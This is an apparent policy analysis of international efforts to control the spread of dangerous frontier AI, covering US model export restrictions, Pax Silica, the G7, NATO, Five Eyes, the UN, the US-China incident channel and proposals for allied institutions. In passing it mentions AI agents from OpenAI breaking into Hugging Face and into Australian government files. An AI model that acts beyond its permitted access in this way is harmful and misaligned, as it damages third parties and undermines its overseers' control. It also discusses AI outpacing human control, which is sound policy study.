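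Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks open models help defenders more than this suggests, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The hospital's slowness is a good reason to want a longer delay, but much of any delay will be wasted unless hospitals get help installing patches.

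The case for delay supports Project Glasswing much better than it supports the June order, which also cut off defenders in allied countries. Washington could avoid much of the substitution that Gomes fears by giving allied defenders access from the start, although some governments would still prefer a model that no foreign government can switch off.

U.S. rules do little about open-weight models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews cover some closed models but not open ones. Axios reported in August that the administration seemed to be considering rules for open models. Such rules could bind American developers, but they would not stop Z.ai from publishing its next open model.

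### What evidence would decide between them

The events of June offer a way to test the substitution argument, because many American organisations got Mythos 5 back before foreign Glasswing partners did. If the foreign partners then adopted Chinese models much more often than similar American organisations did, the restriction was probably a cause. Download numbers alone would not show this, because many companies would try a cheap, capable model even without a restriction. Researchers would have to ask what each organisation used before June, what it used afterwards and why it switched.

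The value of delay is easier to test. Whenever a developer publishes a stronger open-weight model, testers could use it to search for serious flaws in versions of widely used software from before defenders had Mythos Preview. They could then check how many of those flaws had a patch by the day the weights came out, and how many computers had installed it. If most computers had patches for most of the flaws, the months of delay prevented harm. If the patches existed but hospitals and small companies had not installed them, a longer delay would help only if somebody also sped up installation.

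Reports of actual attacks would also help. In August, researchers at the cybersecurity company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. To judge the value of a delay, investigators would need to record which model the attackers used and whether the flaw they exploited already had a fix.

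## Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House asked the State Department to plan a global AI alliance meant to give other countries reasons to adopt controls that matched American ones. It told officials to "encourage partners and allies to follow U.S. controls, and not backfill". If allies still supplied what American companies could no longer sell, the White House recommended using the foreign direct product rule and tariffs against them. It also didn't want to rely only on treaty bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia has a veto.

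Five months later the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI. It is the closest thing yet to the alliance described in the plan, and it has grown quickly. But its members have not asked anybody to match an American control in any of their three joint texts.

### From seven signatories to about 26

The name Pax Silica combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound that manufacturers refine into silicon for chips, according to The Korea Times. Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, runs the initiative. Ten days before the launch, he said that the United States would seek agreements with eight countries, according to Bloomberg's *US Moves to Deepen Minerals Supply in AI Race With China* (2025). Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed with the United States in Washington on 12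 December 2025. The other two countries, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, did not sign that day. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, sent guests, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers almost everything that AI depends on, from mineral refining and energy generation to chips, fibre-optic cables, data centres and frontier models. It isn't binding, and most of its sentences say what the signatories "believe", "seek" or "encourage". Two sentences are relevant to the spread of dangerous AI.

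In the first, the signatories "understand the importance of cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology. "Respective" means that each government keeps its own rules, and the others agree only that it is important to help enforce them. Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures, files the declaration under export licensing requirements, but the declaration contains none.

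In the second, the signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Exactly six months later, the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without exempting any signatory. The restriction was consistent with the declaration, which promised only to try to provide access, but it showed signatories how little they could rely on that promise in a crisis.

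Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined by the end of January 2026, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, and India followed soon afterwards. In the biggest expansion, ten more countries signed at a second summit in Washington in June. The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June.

That brought the coalition to 25 or 26 members, depending on the count. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) gives 25 signatories in August, and *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, gives 26 in November.

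The membership has odd gaps. The June list in The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) names Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland and Greece individually, but not France, Italy or Poland. Canada, which shares intelligence with the United States and attended the launch, is not a member either. Bean reports that critics have called the membership inconsistent for this reason.

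### The June statement on regulation

At the June summit, 35 countries signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

The signatories say only that they "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can test and deploy secure and trusted AI. None agreed to repeal or delay a law. They also plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips, want to make cross-border investment easier, and will explore exporting AI technology together. More governments signed the statement than have joined Pax Silica, probably because signing committed them to so little.

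The statement does not cover criminal misuse of models, testing before release, or the theft of model weights. The signatories support innovation in "trusted" models, both open and closed, but do not define "trusted."

On 25 June, while the Commerce Department's order was still in force, Helberg told the summit that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". Foreign ministers who had just signed the statement could reasonably have been unsure whether his remarks or the order reflected US policy.

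### What ten governments signed in San Francisco

On 15 November 2026 the coalition's core members signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department lists ten signatories: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the department's announcement with the full declaration.

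Most of the declaration is preamble. Its substance is two definitions, which the ten governments offer as a shared understanding of what they need to protect.

"Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and means of production that are essential to AI supply chains. A technology qualifies if "hostile actors" who stole or otherwise obtained it would gain a "meaningful" military or intelligence edge, or could put undue economic pressure on the signatories. It also qualifies if its misuse or unauthorised transfer could seriously endanger the signatories' economies and national security.

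This definition covers most of the ways in which a dangerous AI capability can spread.

| What can spread | Words in the definition that seem to cover it |
|---|---|
| Chips | "goods", "components" |
| Chipmaking machines | "means of production" |
| Model weights | "software" |
| Know-how | "knowledge" |
| Access to a running model | None directly, though "misuse" may reach it |

American lawyers have been arguing about the gap in the last row since the June order. The definition is otherwise broad. The governments didn't say who counts as a hostile actor, so the term could include criminals and terrorists as well as states. "Misuse" could also cover harm done by someone who obtained a technology lawfully.

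But the definition is hard to apply. When BIS sets a limit of 12 million TPP, officials can calculate whether a data centre has passed it. They have to use judgement to decide whether a particular Dutch lithography machine would give China a "meaningful" military advantage, so two governments could accept the definition and still disagree about the machine.

"Critical infrastructure" here has a narrower meaning than usual, covering the physical and digital systems that underpin AI supply chains. These include ports, terminals, transport, communications and logistics networks, the energy and computer systems they run on, and the platforms that manage them. The danger could be disruption, hostile control or the exposure of data. Hospitals, the usual example in warnings about AI hacking, would probably not count. The emphasis on ports suggests US officials were thinking partly about Chinese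 companies that own or equip foreign terminals, although Tseng, writing for The Epoch Times, notes that the declaration does not name China.

The governments then "affirm" that protecting all this is "a shared endeavor". They also repeat the clause from December about cooperating on the enforcement of their respective policies, again in the preamble. The only new thing they resolve to do is to set up working groups. The State Department proposes five:

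- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- AI adoption in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- safe harbors and supply chain security hubs
- AI security and resilience

The first two are about using more AI. The last seems the natural place to discuss stolen weights or distillation. The announcement doesn't make clear whether "safe harbors" means secure ports or legal protection for companies that follow certain rules. Officials at the meeting discussed what the groups could deliver in the next six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), a report from the Emirati state news agency WAM. That would be by about May 2027.

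### Whether it could stop a theft or a transfer

If American officials suspected that AI servers in Singapore were headed to China, they could cite the enforcement clause and remind Singapore that it has twice agreed that cooperation is important. Singapore could then inspect the shipment, or it could repeat its old position that it has no duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Either response would be compatible with the declaration, though the second would be more awkward than before.

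No other clause comes closer to stopping a shipment. The declaration creates no legal obligation and, according to *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”*, an article on the Italian technology news site Key4biz, provides no money. The governments didn't appoint anyone to monitor compliance, and they didn't agree to report on what they do. They also set no penalty for ignoring the declaration, though a member that did so would lose some goodwill.

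It might lose something else, because Washington controls things that the signatories want. Signing did not exempt Singapore from the rule that BIS released the same day, which made it one of five countries whose chip imports now need a licence. BIS considers a country's cooperation on enforcement when it decides on licence applications. This gives Singapore a stronger reason to inspect the pallet than anything its representative signed that Sunday.

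Of the five countries where BIS most fears smuggling, only Singapore signed the declaration, so it has little to offer there. Thailand did not sign, and Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil have instead joined a Chinese-led AI organisation. Japan, which has toolmakers, and South Korea, which has memory makers, signed the declaration, but two of the most important suppliers, the Netherlands (home to ASML) and Taiwan (home to TSMC), had not signed when it came out.

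Pax Pass, a Pax Silica project, could help with enforcement more directly. It will check cargo, assess its risk with AI and speed approved shipments of AI goods through Panama. Helberg committed $50 million in foreign aid to it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Pax Silica Summit*. Bean points out that tracking goods in real time could also help governments enforce export controls on chips.

If most honest exporters enrolled in the scheme, customs officers would have fewer other shipments to search, though smugglers would be unlikely to enrol. The scheme's location in Panama is a bigger weakness for now, since the known smuggling cases ran through Southeast Asia. Bean writes that a second phase would include India and Indonesia, and the Indonesian part would do more against smuggling than the Panamanian one.

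### Helberg's case for a loose coalition

Helberg presents Pax Silica's lack of formal structure as an advantage. In June he called it "an action platform" and "not another international bureaucracy", and said that partners try out projects and copy those that work. After the San Francisco signing he wrote, "Defining these foundations together lets us protect them together," as quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

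This argument has some merit. Governments that disagree about what is dangerous will not keep matching controls for long. Governments can also agree on a loose text quickly. Pax Silica produced three in eleven months, whereas the American version of Wassenaar's intrusion software control took more than eight years to come into force. If the working groups turn the November definitions into a common list of items, the declaration will have been a useful first step.

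Bean supports Pax Silica and considers it the best-placed group of its kind, but he found few tangible outcomes by the summer. The outcomes he names are Pax Pass and a school for manufacturing leaders at Stanford University. An industrial zone in the Philippines and a fund that would bring together Japanese, Singaporean and Emirati investors still had no firm deals. He wanted concrete investments, contracts to buy minerals or money from Congress by the first anniversary on 12 December 2026.

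Even if all of those arrived, they would mostly show that Pax Silica can build things. This would help allies depend less on China, which was the original aim, but it wouldn't keep criminals from getting a dangerous model. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* also describes the initiative as a novel attempt to compete with China on AI supply chains through a coalition, and leaves open whether it will succeed.

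### Europe's argument over sovereignty

Before the signing, EU countries objected to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and risks to their freedom to regulate, Euronews reported on 12 November (*Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). The Americans responded with a footnote explaining that "superintelligence" refers to artificial intelligence for some participants, but the definitions remained broad.

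No EU member signed on 15 November. According to the Turkish news site Anews, Helberg told the Financial Times that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission would probably sign the following week. As of late November, there were no public reports that any of them had signed. The Standard still counted ten signatories in the week after the Shenzhen summit of 19 November.

The hesitation stems from a disagreement about what "digital sovereignty" means. For some Europeans, it means being able to make important technology at home, or at least to choose freely among suppliers. Helberg rejected the first idea in June, saying that sovereignty in the AI age is not the ability to recreate existing technologies. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's national AI directorate, goes further in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. He argues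 that real sovereignty comes from "deep alliances" and calls this "Collaborative Sovereignty".

The European Commission holds that Europe can build its own capacity while it works with the United States. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents international cooperation as a contribution to the EU's technological sovereignty, and notes that the signature came shortly after a package of measures that included a new law to strengthen European chip supply.

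Key4biz accepts that Europe would gain from sharing information about risks and preparing for disruption. But the declaration guarantees Europe no share of chip production, data centres or AI models. Key4biz worries that if the governments agree on a broad definition now and settle the practical rules later, Europeans could end up coordinating restrictions on China without guaranteed access to the technology they are helping to protect. Cooperation might then make the supply chain safer but leave it under other countries' control.

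The events of June support this worry more than they support Helberg's assurances. On the day the Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration, which includes a promise to try to share the full range of AI technology, the American order was keeping Mythos from the EU's cybersecurity agency. Europe can rely on American models only while Washington allows access to them. The same is true of the parts ASML buys in the United States, which the MATCH Act would let Washington restrict.

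Still, refusing to sign would leave European officials out of the working groups that may decide what counts as sensitive, and it wouldn't give Europe a frontier model or a source of American parts. Europe would do better to join and press for a commitment on access in return. The Dutch have some leverage because no other country can replace ASML.

The objection about regulation seems weaker legally than politically. A non-binding declaration can't change an EU statute, and the Commission said in July that its laws were not up for negotiation. But Helberg said early in 2026 that the United States would "resist the extraterritorial reach of censorship and burdensome regulations", according to New India Abroad. EU law on AI applies to American companies that sell in Europe, so Brussels was a likely target. A permanent working group on "pro-innovation" policy would give Washington a regular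 place to argue against such regulation.

### Why India and the Emirates joined

India had less to lose by joining because it had faced a cap on its chip imports under the Diffusion Rule. The Carnegie Endowment reported in March 2026 that some observers described Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. After facing the cap, India had an obvious interest in becoming an insider.

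Indian newspapers presented the coalition mainly as a semiconductor group. Sergio Gor, the American ambassador, described a silicon supply chain linked to minerals, energy and advanced manufacturing. Carnegie notes that the State Department had always said Pax Silica was more about AI than chips. The text's vagueness, which bothers Europeans, may have helped here because each side could read it the way it wanted.

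The attraction is plainer for the United Arab Emirates, which needs a steady supply of American chips for its AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Omran Sharaf, who attended the San Francisco signing, asked in June for a role in designing American controls, and the working groups may give him one. The groups would be much less useful to him if BIS continued to write its rules without consulting them, as it seems to have done with the 15 November rule.

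### China's charge of an exclusive bloc

On 16 November Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry, said AI was "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings". When Pax Silica began, the State Department had said it wasn't meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster.

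China is right that Washington chooses the members and that the coalition began as an effort to depend less on China. But "bloc" is less accurate, because Pax Silica doesn't stop its members from working with Beijing, and several do. Within days of signing in San Francisco, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister promoted practical cooperation with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. The United States was also talking to China that week about how to warn each other of AI incidents, though VOA reports that the warning mechanism was not yet working.

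In July, China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai with 29 founding members. The Standard reports that it soon had 37 members, most of them developing countries. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

Members have another reason to keep on good terms with Beijing. The Standard cites International Energy Agency figures showing that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%. A government that cut off chips or machines to China could lose the gallium or graphite that its own factories need. The San Francisco signatories call for "coordinated efforts" against economic coercion, but none has promised to share its minerals with a partner that Beijing punishes for enforcing an American export control.

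## General forums: the G7, G20, NATO, Five Eyes and the United Nations

The United States set up Pax Silica and chooses who may join. It has less control over the older forums where governments also discuss dangerous AI. None of these was created to deal with dangerous AI, but they bring heads of government together, and two of them, the G20 and the United Nations, include China.

| Forum | Members | How it decides |
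|---|---|---|
| G7 | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States; the EU also takes part | Consensus |
| G20 | 19 large economies, including China and Russia, plus the EU and the African Union | Consensus |
| NATO | 32 countries in Europe and North America | Consensus |
| Five Eyes | Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States | Agencies agree case by case |
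| UN General Assembly | 193 countries | Votes, usually without binding force |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries | Nine votes, with a veto for Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States |

Only the Security Council can order governments to restrict exports. The others can produce promises, joint advice and, in NATO's case, shared equipment.

### The G7: from Hiroshima to Evian

In October 2023 the G7 published a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The code is named after the Hiroshima summit where work on it began. The G7 leaders asked developers to check their models before release for dangerous abilities, including the ability to help with hacking or with making biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They also asked developers to protect model weights from theft, watch for misuse and share information about incidents.

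The list is sensible, but companies follow it voluntarily. Since February 2025 the OECD has collected reports in which developers describe how they apply the code. Because developers write the reports themselves, readers learn only what a company claims to do.

The code also doesn't cover which foreign customers may use a model. That had become the urgent question by the time the leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. The Commerce Department had cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the talks on the last day with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). The G7 Research Group, which tracks the summits from the University of Toronto, notes that AI company chiefs had never attended a G7 working session before.

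At their summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) mentions another idea from the summit, a US-led coalition to shape AI rules.

The written result was more modest. In a statement mainly about economic growth, the G7 (2026) leaders gave their finance ministers and central bank governors the job of assessing, with regulators and cybersecurity experts, how frontier AI models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. The G7 Research Group thinks the summit produced fewer digital commitments but made up for it in substance. On access, at least, that substance is hard to see. Nine days after the summit, Commerce restored Mythos 5 to more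 than 100 institutions, all of them American.

### NATO's summit in Ankara

NATO members can agree on common defence plans, set standards for their forces and buy equipment together. In 2025 the alliance bought an AI system from the American company Palantir for its military headquarters. But NATO has no say over which allies may use an American model.

Just before NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that this control gave President Trump unusual leverage. European governments wanted the Mythos model, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it. In a US government test, Mythos had found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours. Stanciuc expected the official programme to barely mention the subject and the allies to argue about it outside the formal sessions.

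Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, said that if allies moved first, they could have every capability that adversaries have. Estonia needs American permission to move first with the best models.

The United States has reasons to hesitate. A model given to all 32 allies would be only as safe as the least careful of them. US agencies were also testing Mythos for both digital espionage and defence, and an agency that spies through unfixed flaws may not want many other people finding and fixing them, though no official has given that as a reason. NATO itself was reportedly among the new Project Glasswing partners in early June, so it may have been promised a tool that some of its members could not get.

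NATO would be a reasonable place to decide who gets access, since its members already vet staff and share secrets. But all 32 member governments must agree to any NATO decision, while the US Commerce Department can change access by sending a letter.

### The Five Eyes warning

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to share intercepted communications. Its agencies exchange intelligence and publish joint advice, and each government then decides for itself what to do.

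In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, a three-page warning dated 22 June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies said they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. According to Cybersecurity Dive, two American agencies signed the warning, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), along with one agency from each of the other countries.

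Their advice was mostly familiar: install security fixes quickly, limit access to important systems, and disconnect systems that don't need the internet. Hindustan Times' *AI-powered cyber threats are months away, not years* reports that they also encouraged organisations to use AI to find their own weaknesses. The American order was still in force that day, so organisations could not use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for this.

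If anything, the agencies were cautious about the timing, since Z.ai had published GLM-5.2, with its strong hacking skills, six days earlier.

The warning gave the five governments a common description of the danger, but they had not agreed to share the models that could help them prepare for it.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used to scramble data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Allied governments rely on many of the same methods as the United States.

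The companies had told the US government about their discovery privately, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Anthropic had published a highly theoretical result that week, but an American official said the warning concerned a different discovery. Officials have not named the companies that made it or the systems it affects.

The NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to "post-quantum" encryption, which should withstand both today's computers and the quantum computers still in development. The hurry makes sense even if nobody can yet break the old methods, because a spy can record an encrypted message today and read it once the technique arrives. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Britain and the United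 States had been aiming to finish the change by the start of 2031.

In a separate statement, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said the advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". They also expected such capabilities to reach criminals and American adversaries, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports. The White House repeated the reassurance the next day, after officials met six technology companies (CNA, 2026).

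No public evidence shows whether Washington told allied governments before 2 December. Some companies knew. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that "we were briefed on something" and couldn't yet give the details. The agencies said they would keep working with Congress, industry, state and local governments and the public, but didn't mention foreign governments. The five countries' agencies had issued their June warning together, but this time all three signatories were American.

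That is weak evidence, since the NSA could have told its British counterpart privately. Washington also had good reason to tell few people, because a description of the weakness would help anyone trying to exploit it. But allies hold American secrets on their own networks, so if they learned of the problem from the news, they lost time they could have used to protect those secrets as well as their own.

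### The United Nations

The United States once led on AI at the UN. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. In August 2025 the Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

The dialogue lets governments compare policies. It excludes military uses of AI and cannot impose rules. Even so, the Trump administration dislikes the move towards international oversight. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

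On 23 September 2026 Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. The briefing did not commit any country to act, but the Council can pass resolutions that do. In 2004 it required every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, and to control exports that could help make them. A similar resolution on AI would cover Chinese companies such as Z.ai as well as American ones such as Anthropic, but China, Russia or the United States could veto it.

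The United States has gathered more support for its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it launched in February 2023. By late 2024, 58 governments had endorsed it. They agree to test military AI, keep people accountable for its use and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration isn't binding and doesn't limit who may obtain the technology. Its current standing is unclear. In February 2026 the United States declined to sign a separate declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain.

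### The US-China channel for AI incidents

The United States has made its most important new arrangement on AI incidents outside these forums, with China. It began at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, after which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "nonstate actors" from getting powerful models.

In July, MacCarthy and Schonander argued for the Brookings Institution that talks between the United States and China should stay a modest exchange between technical experts. Each side would explain how it tests whether models can help with hacking or weapons, and neither would make its own safety measures depend on a concession from the other. They cite a failed meeting in Geneva in May 2024 that drifted into trade and politics. The Americans had sent technical experts to it, and the Chinese had sent political and foreign policy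 officials.

They also advised Washington not to press China to restrict open-weight models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. They are probably right about Beijing's reaction, but talks that leave out open-weight models can achieve only part of what Bessent described.

In September President Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed on more than MacCarthy and Schonander had thought realistic. The White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said both leaders would now say "super intelligence", but the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

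The channel is meant to prevent a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis. If AI agents from an American company accidentally broke into a Chinese power network, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers. A call from Washington might persuade them that nobody had ordered it, if they trusted the caller. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that a hotline's usefulness depends on who is at each end and what counts as an "incident". The term could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

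It was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA, and senior officials were still relying on direct contact with one another. Bessent hoped to use the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how the countries would warn each other and to exchange methods for testing models before release.

Trump and Xi met for an hour at APEC on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, according to the Chinese account in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Early reports of the meeting did not define an incident or give a date for the channel to open. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day, and China had threatened countermeasures. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the safety talks, but the same two governments have to handle both.

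Trump has also limited what the talks can cover. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said in September, as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The terms the United States and China have described don't provide for informing allies. Allies can be the victims, as Australia was when OpenAI's agents got into files on a government website. If a similar incident involved a Japanese port and a Chinese server, the United States and China might discuss it before Japan knew. The United States could warn allies through its ordinary intelligence links, but it has not publicly committed to doing so.

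The order of events must also have looked odd to British officials. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from Britain's testers, and by November Bessent was preparing to share testing methods with China. The White House had dropped its request by then, and testing methods are much less sensitive than models, but an ally could still fairly ask to be told at least as much as China is.

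### Burnham, Trump and the argument over global rules

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants to go beyond separate arrangements like these. In New York in September, he called for a "single set of global principles and standards", according to Business Standard. He presented Britain as an honest broker that could use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a worldwide agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Trump dismissed any suggestion of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

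The State Department had been less absolute in June. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, said the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in working with other countries to identify "real-world harms", such as cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He also said the administration had not made a final decision, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*.

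The American objection is partly about who writes the rules. China and Russia sit in the UN and the G20, and US officials fear the two countries would shape standards to suit themselves. The 2025 AI Action Plan also criticized "vague 'codes of conduct'", which describes the G7's Hiroshima code fairly well. Burnham responds that the risks cross borders regardless of who writes the rules.

On 30 November he gave his plan a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

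- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Only the last aim is directly about proliferation. Burnham's main worry was that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little human involvement. UK AISI had told him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute was "highly uncertain" about this, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026).

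The two governments' positions are closer than their language suggests. Six American technology companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and CNA reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December to monitor model safety. This commitment is close to Burnham's third aim. None of his four aims requires the kind of supranational body that Helberg objects to. For instance, governments could adopt a common test for hacking ability and each apply it under their own law.

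Britain is seeking international agreement before it passes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This weakens its position, because Burnham is asking other governments to accept principles that Britain hasn't yet made binding on developers at home.

The first opportunity to narrow the gap is the G20 summit that Trump will host at his golf club in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. UK AISI has promised to publish details of proposed international standards before then. The United States chose deregulation, energy supply chains and new technology as the themes of its G20 year, which leaves room to discuss AI but little room to restrict it. Trump and Xi are also due to meet there, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

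In 2027 Britain will chair the G20 and the United States will chair the G7. The United States could use its year as chair to revive the "trusted partners" scheme from Evian, which would need a few close allies to agree. A G20 compact would be harder for Burnham to secure, because China, Russia and the United States would all have to accept the same text.

Burnham also has little time. The leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost a year after he announced the plan, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026). If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best models in hacking, anyone will be able to download models that hack as well as today's best well before the summit. Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait until then to act.

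## Proposals for a permanent allied arrangement

Today's arrangements are separate, and Washington can interrupt allies' access to models with a letter or a private request. Four proposals from 2024 and 2025 would replace them with something more permanent. Their biggest difference is over China. Most would shut it out or deter it, but one would give it a veto.

### Belfield's four institutions

The most detailed plan for allies comes from a researcher at Cambridge. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. He describes four institutions that could grow out of existing ones:

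- Each government would regulate its own developers. A company would have to notify it before a training run of more than about 10^26 calculations, and might later need its approval.
- An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that members followed them, eventually by inspecting data centres. It would develop from the network of testing institutes.
- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would not export large numbers of the most advanced chips to any country that had failed to meet the agency's standards.
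- The United States, its allies and the leading companies would jointly build the largest data centres and train frontier models in them.

The arrangement would reward countries by supplying them with chips and penalise them by withholding chips. A country couldn't rely on a stockpile for long, because each new generation of chips makes the last one uncompetitive. There are also few suppliers to organise. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He thinks a register of who owns the chips could start with reports from six firms.

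Officials could detect smuggling by sending each chip a coded message and timing its response. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the sender.

Belfield models the joint project on the F-35 fighter, for which allies pay different shares of the costs and get different levels of access. The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave. But leaving would be a weak threat once an ally had helped pay for data centres in the United States.

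He also compares the joint project with one run by companies and one run by a single government. He thinks the joint project would be the safest and most legitimate of the three, but somewhat less secure than the single-government project and the least likely to happen.

### Deterrence and an "entente"

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. The strategy relies more on deterrence than on membership in an alliance. The Center for AI Safety describes its central idea, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", as a version of nuclear deterrence. No state would try to dominate the others through AI, because each would know in advance that the others would sabotage its project.

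For this to work, governments would need to warn one another clearly about how a conflict could escalate, know something about what happens in each other's data centres, and build their data centres far from cities.

AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* has separate measures for terrorists because they have no data centre to threaten. These are to track chips, guard model weights like classified intelligence, and build safeguards against misuse into models. The tracking would need the help of allied governments, since smugglers use their ports.

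*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that enforcement by sabotage would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently, and that it could lead to war. If developers learned to withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, the threat of missile strikes would be the only means of enforcement left. An ally hosting a large American data centre could then become a target in a dispute it had no part in.

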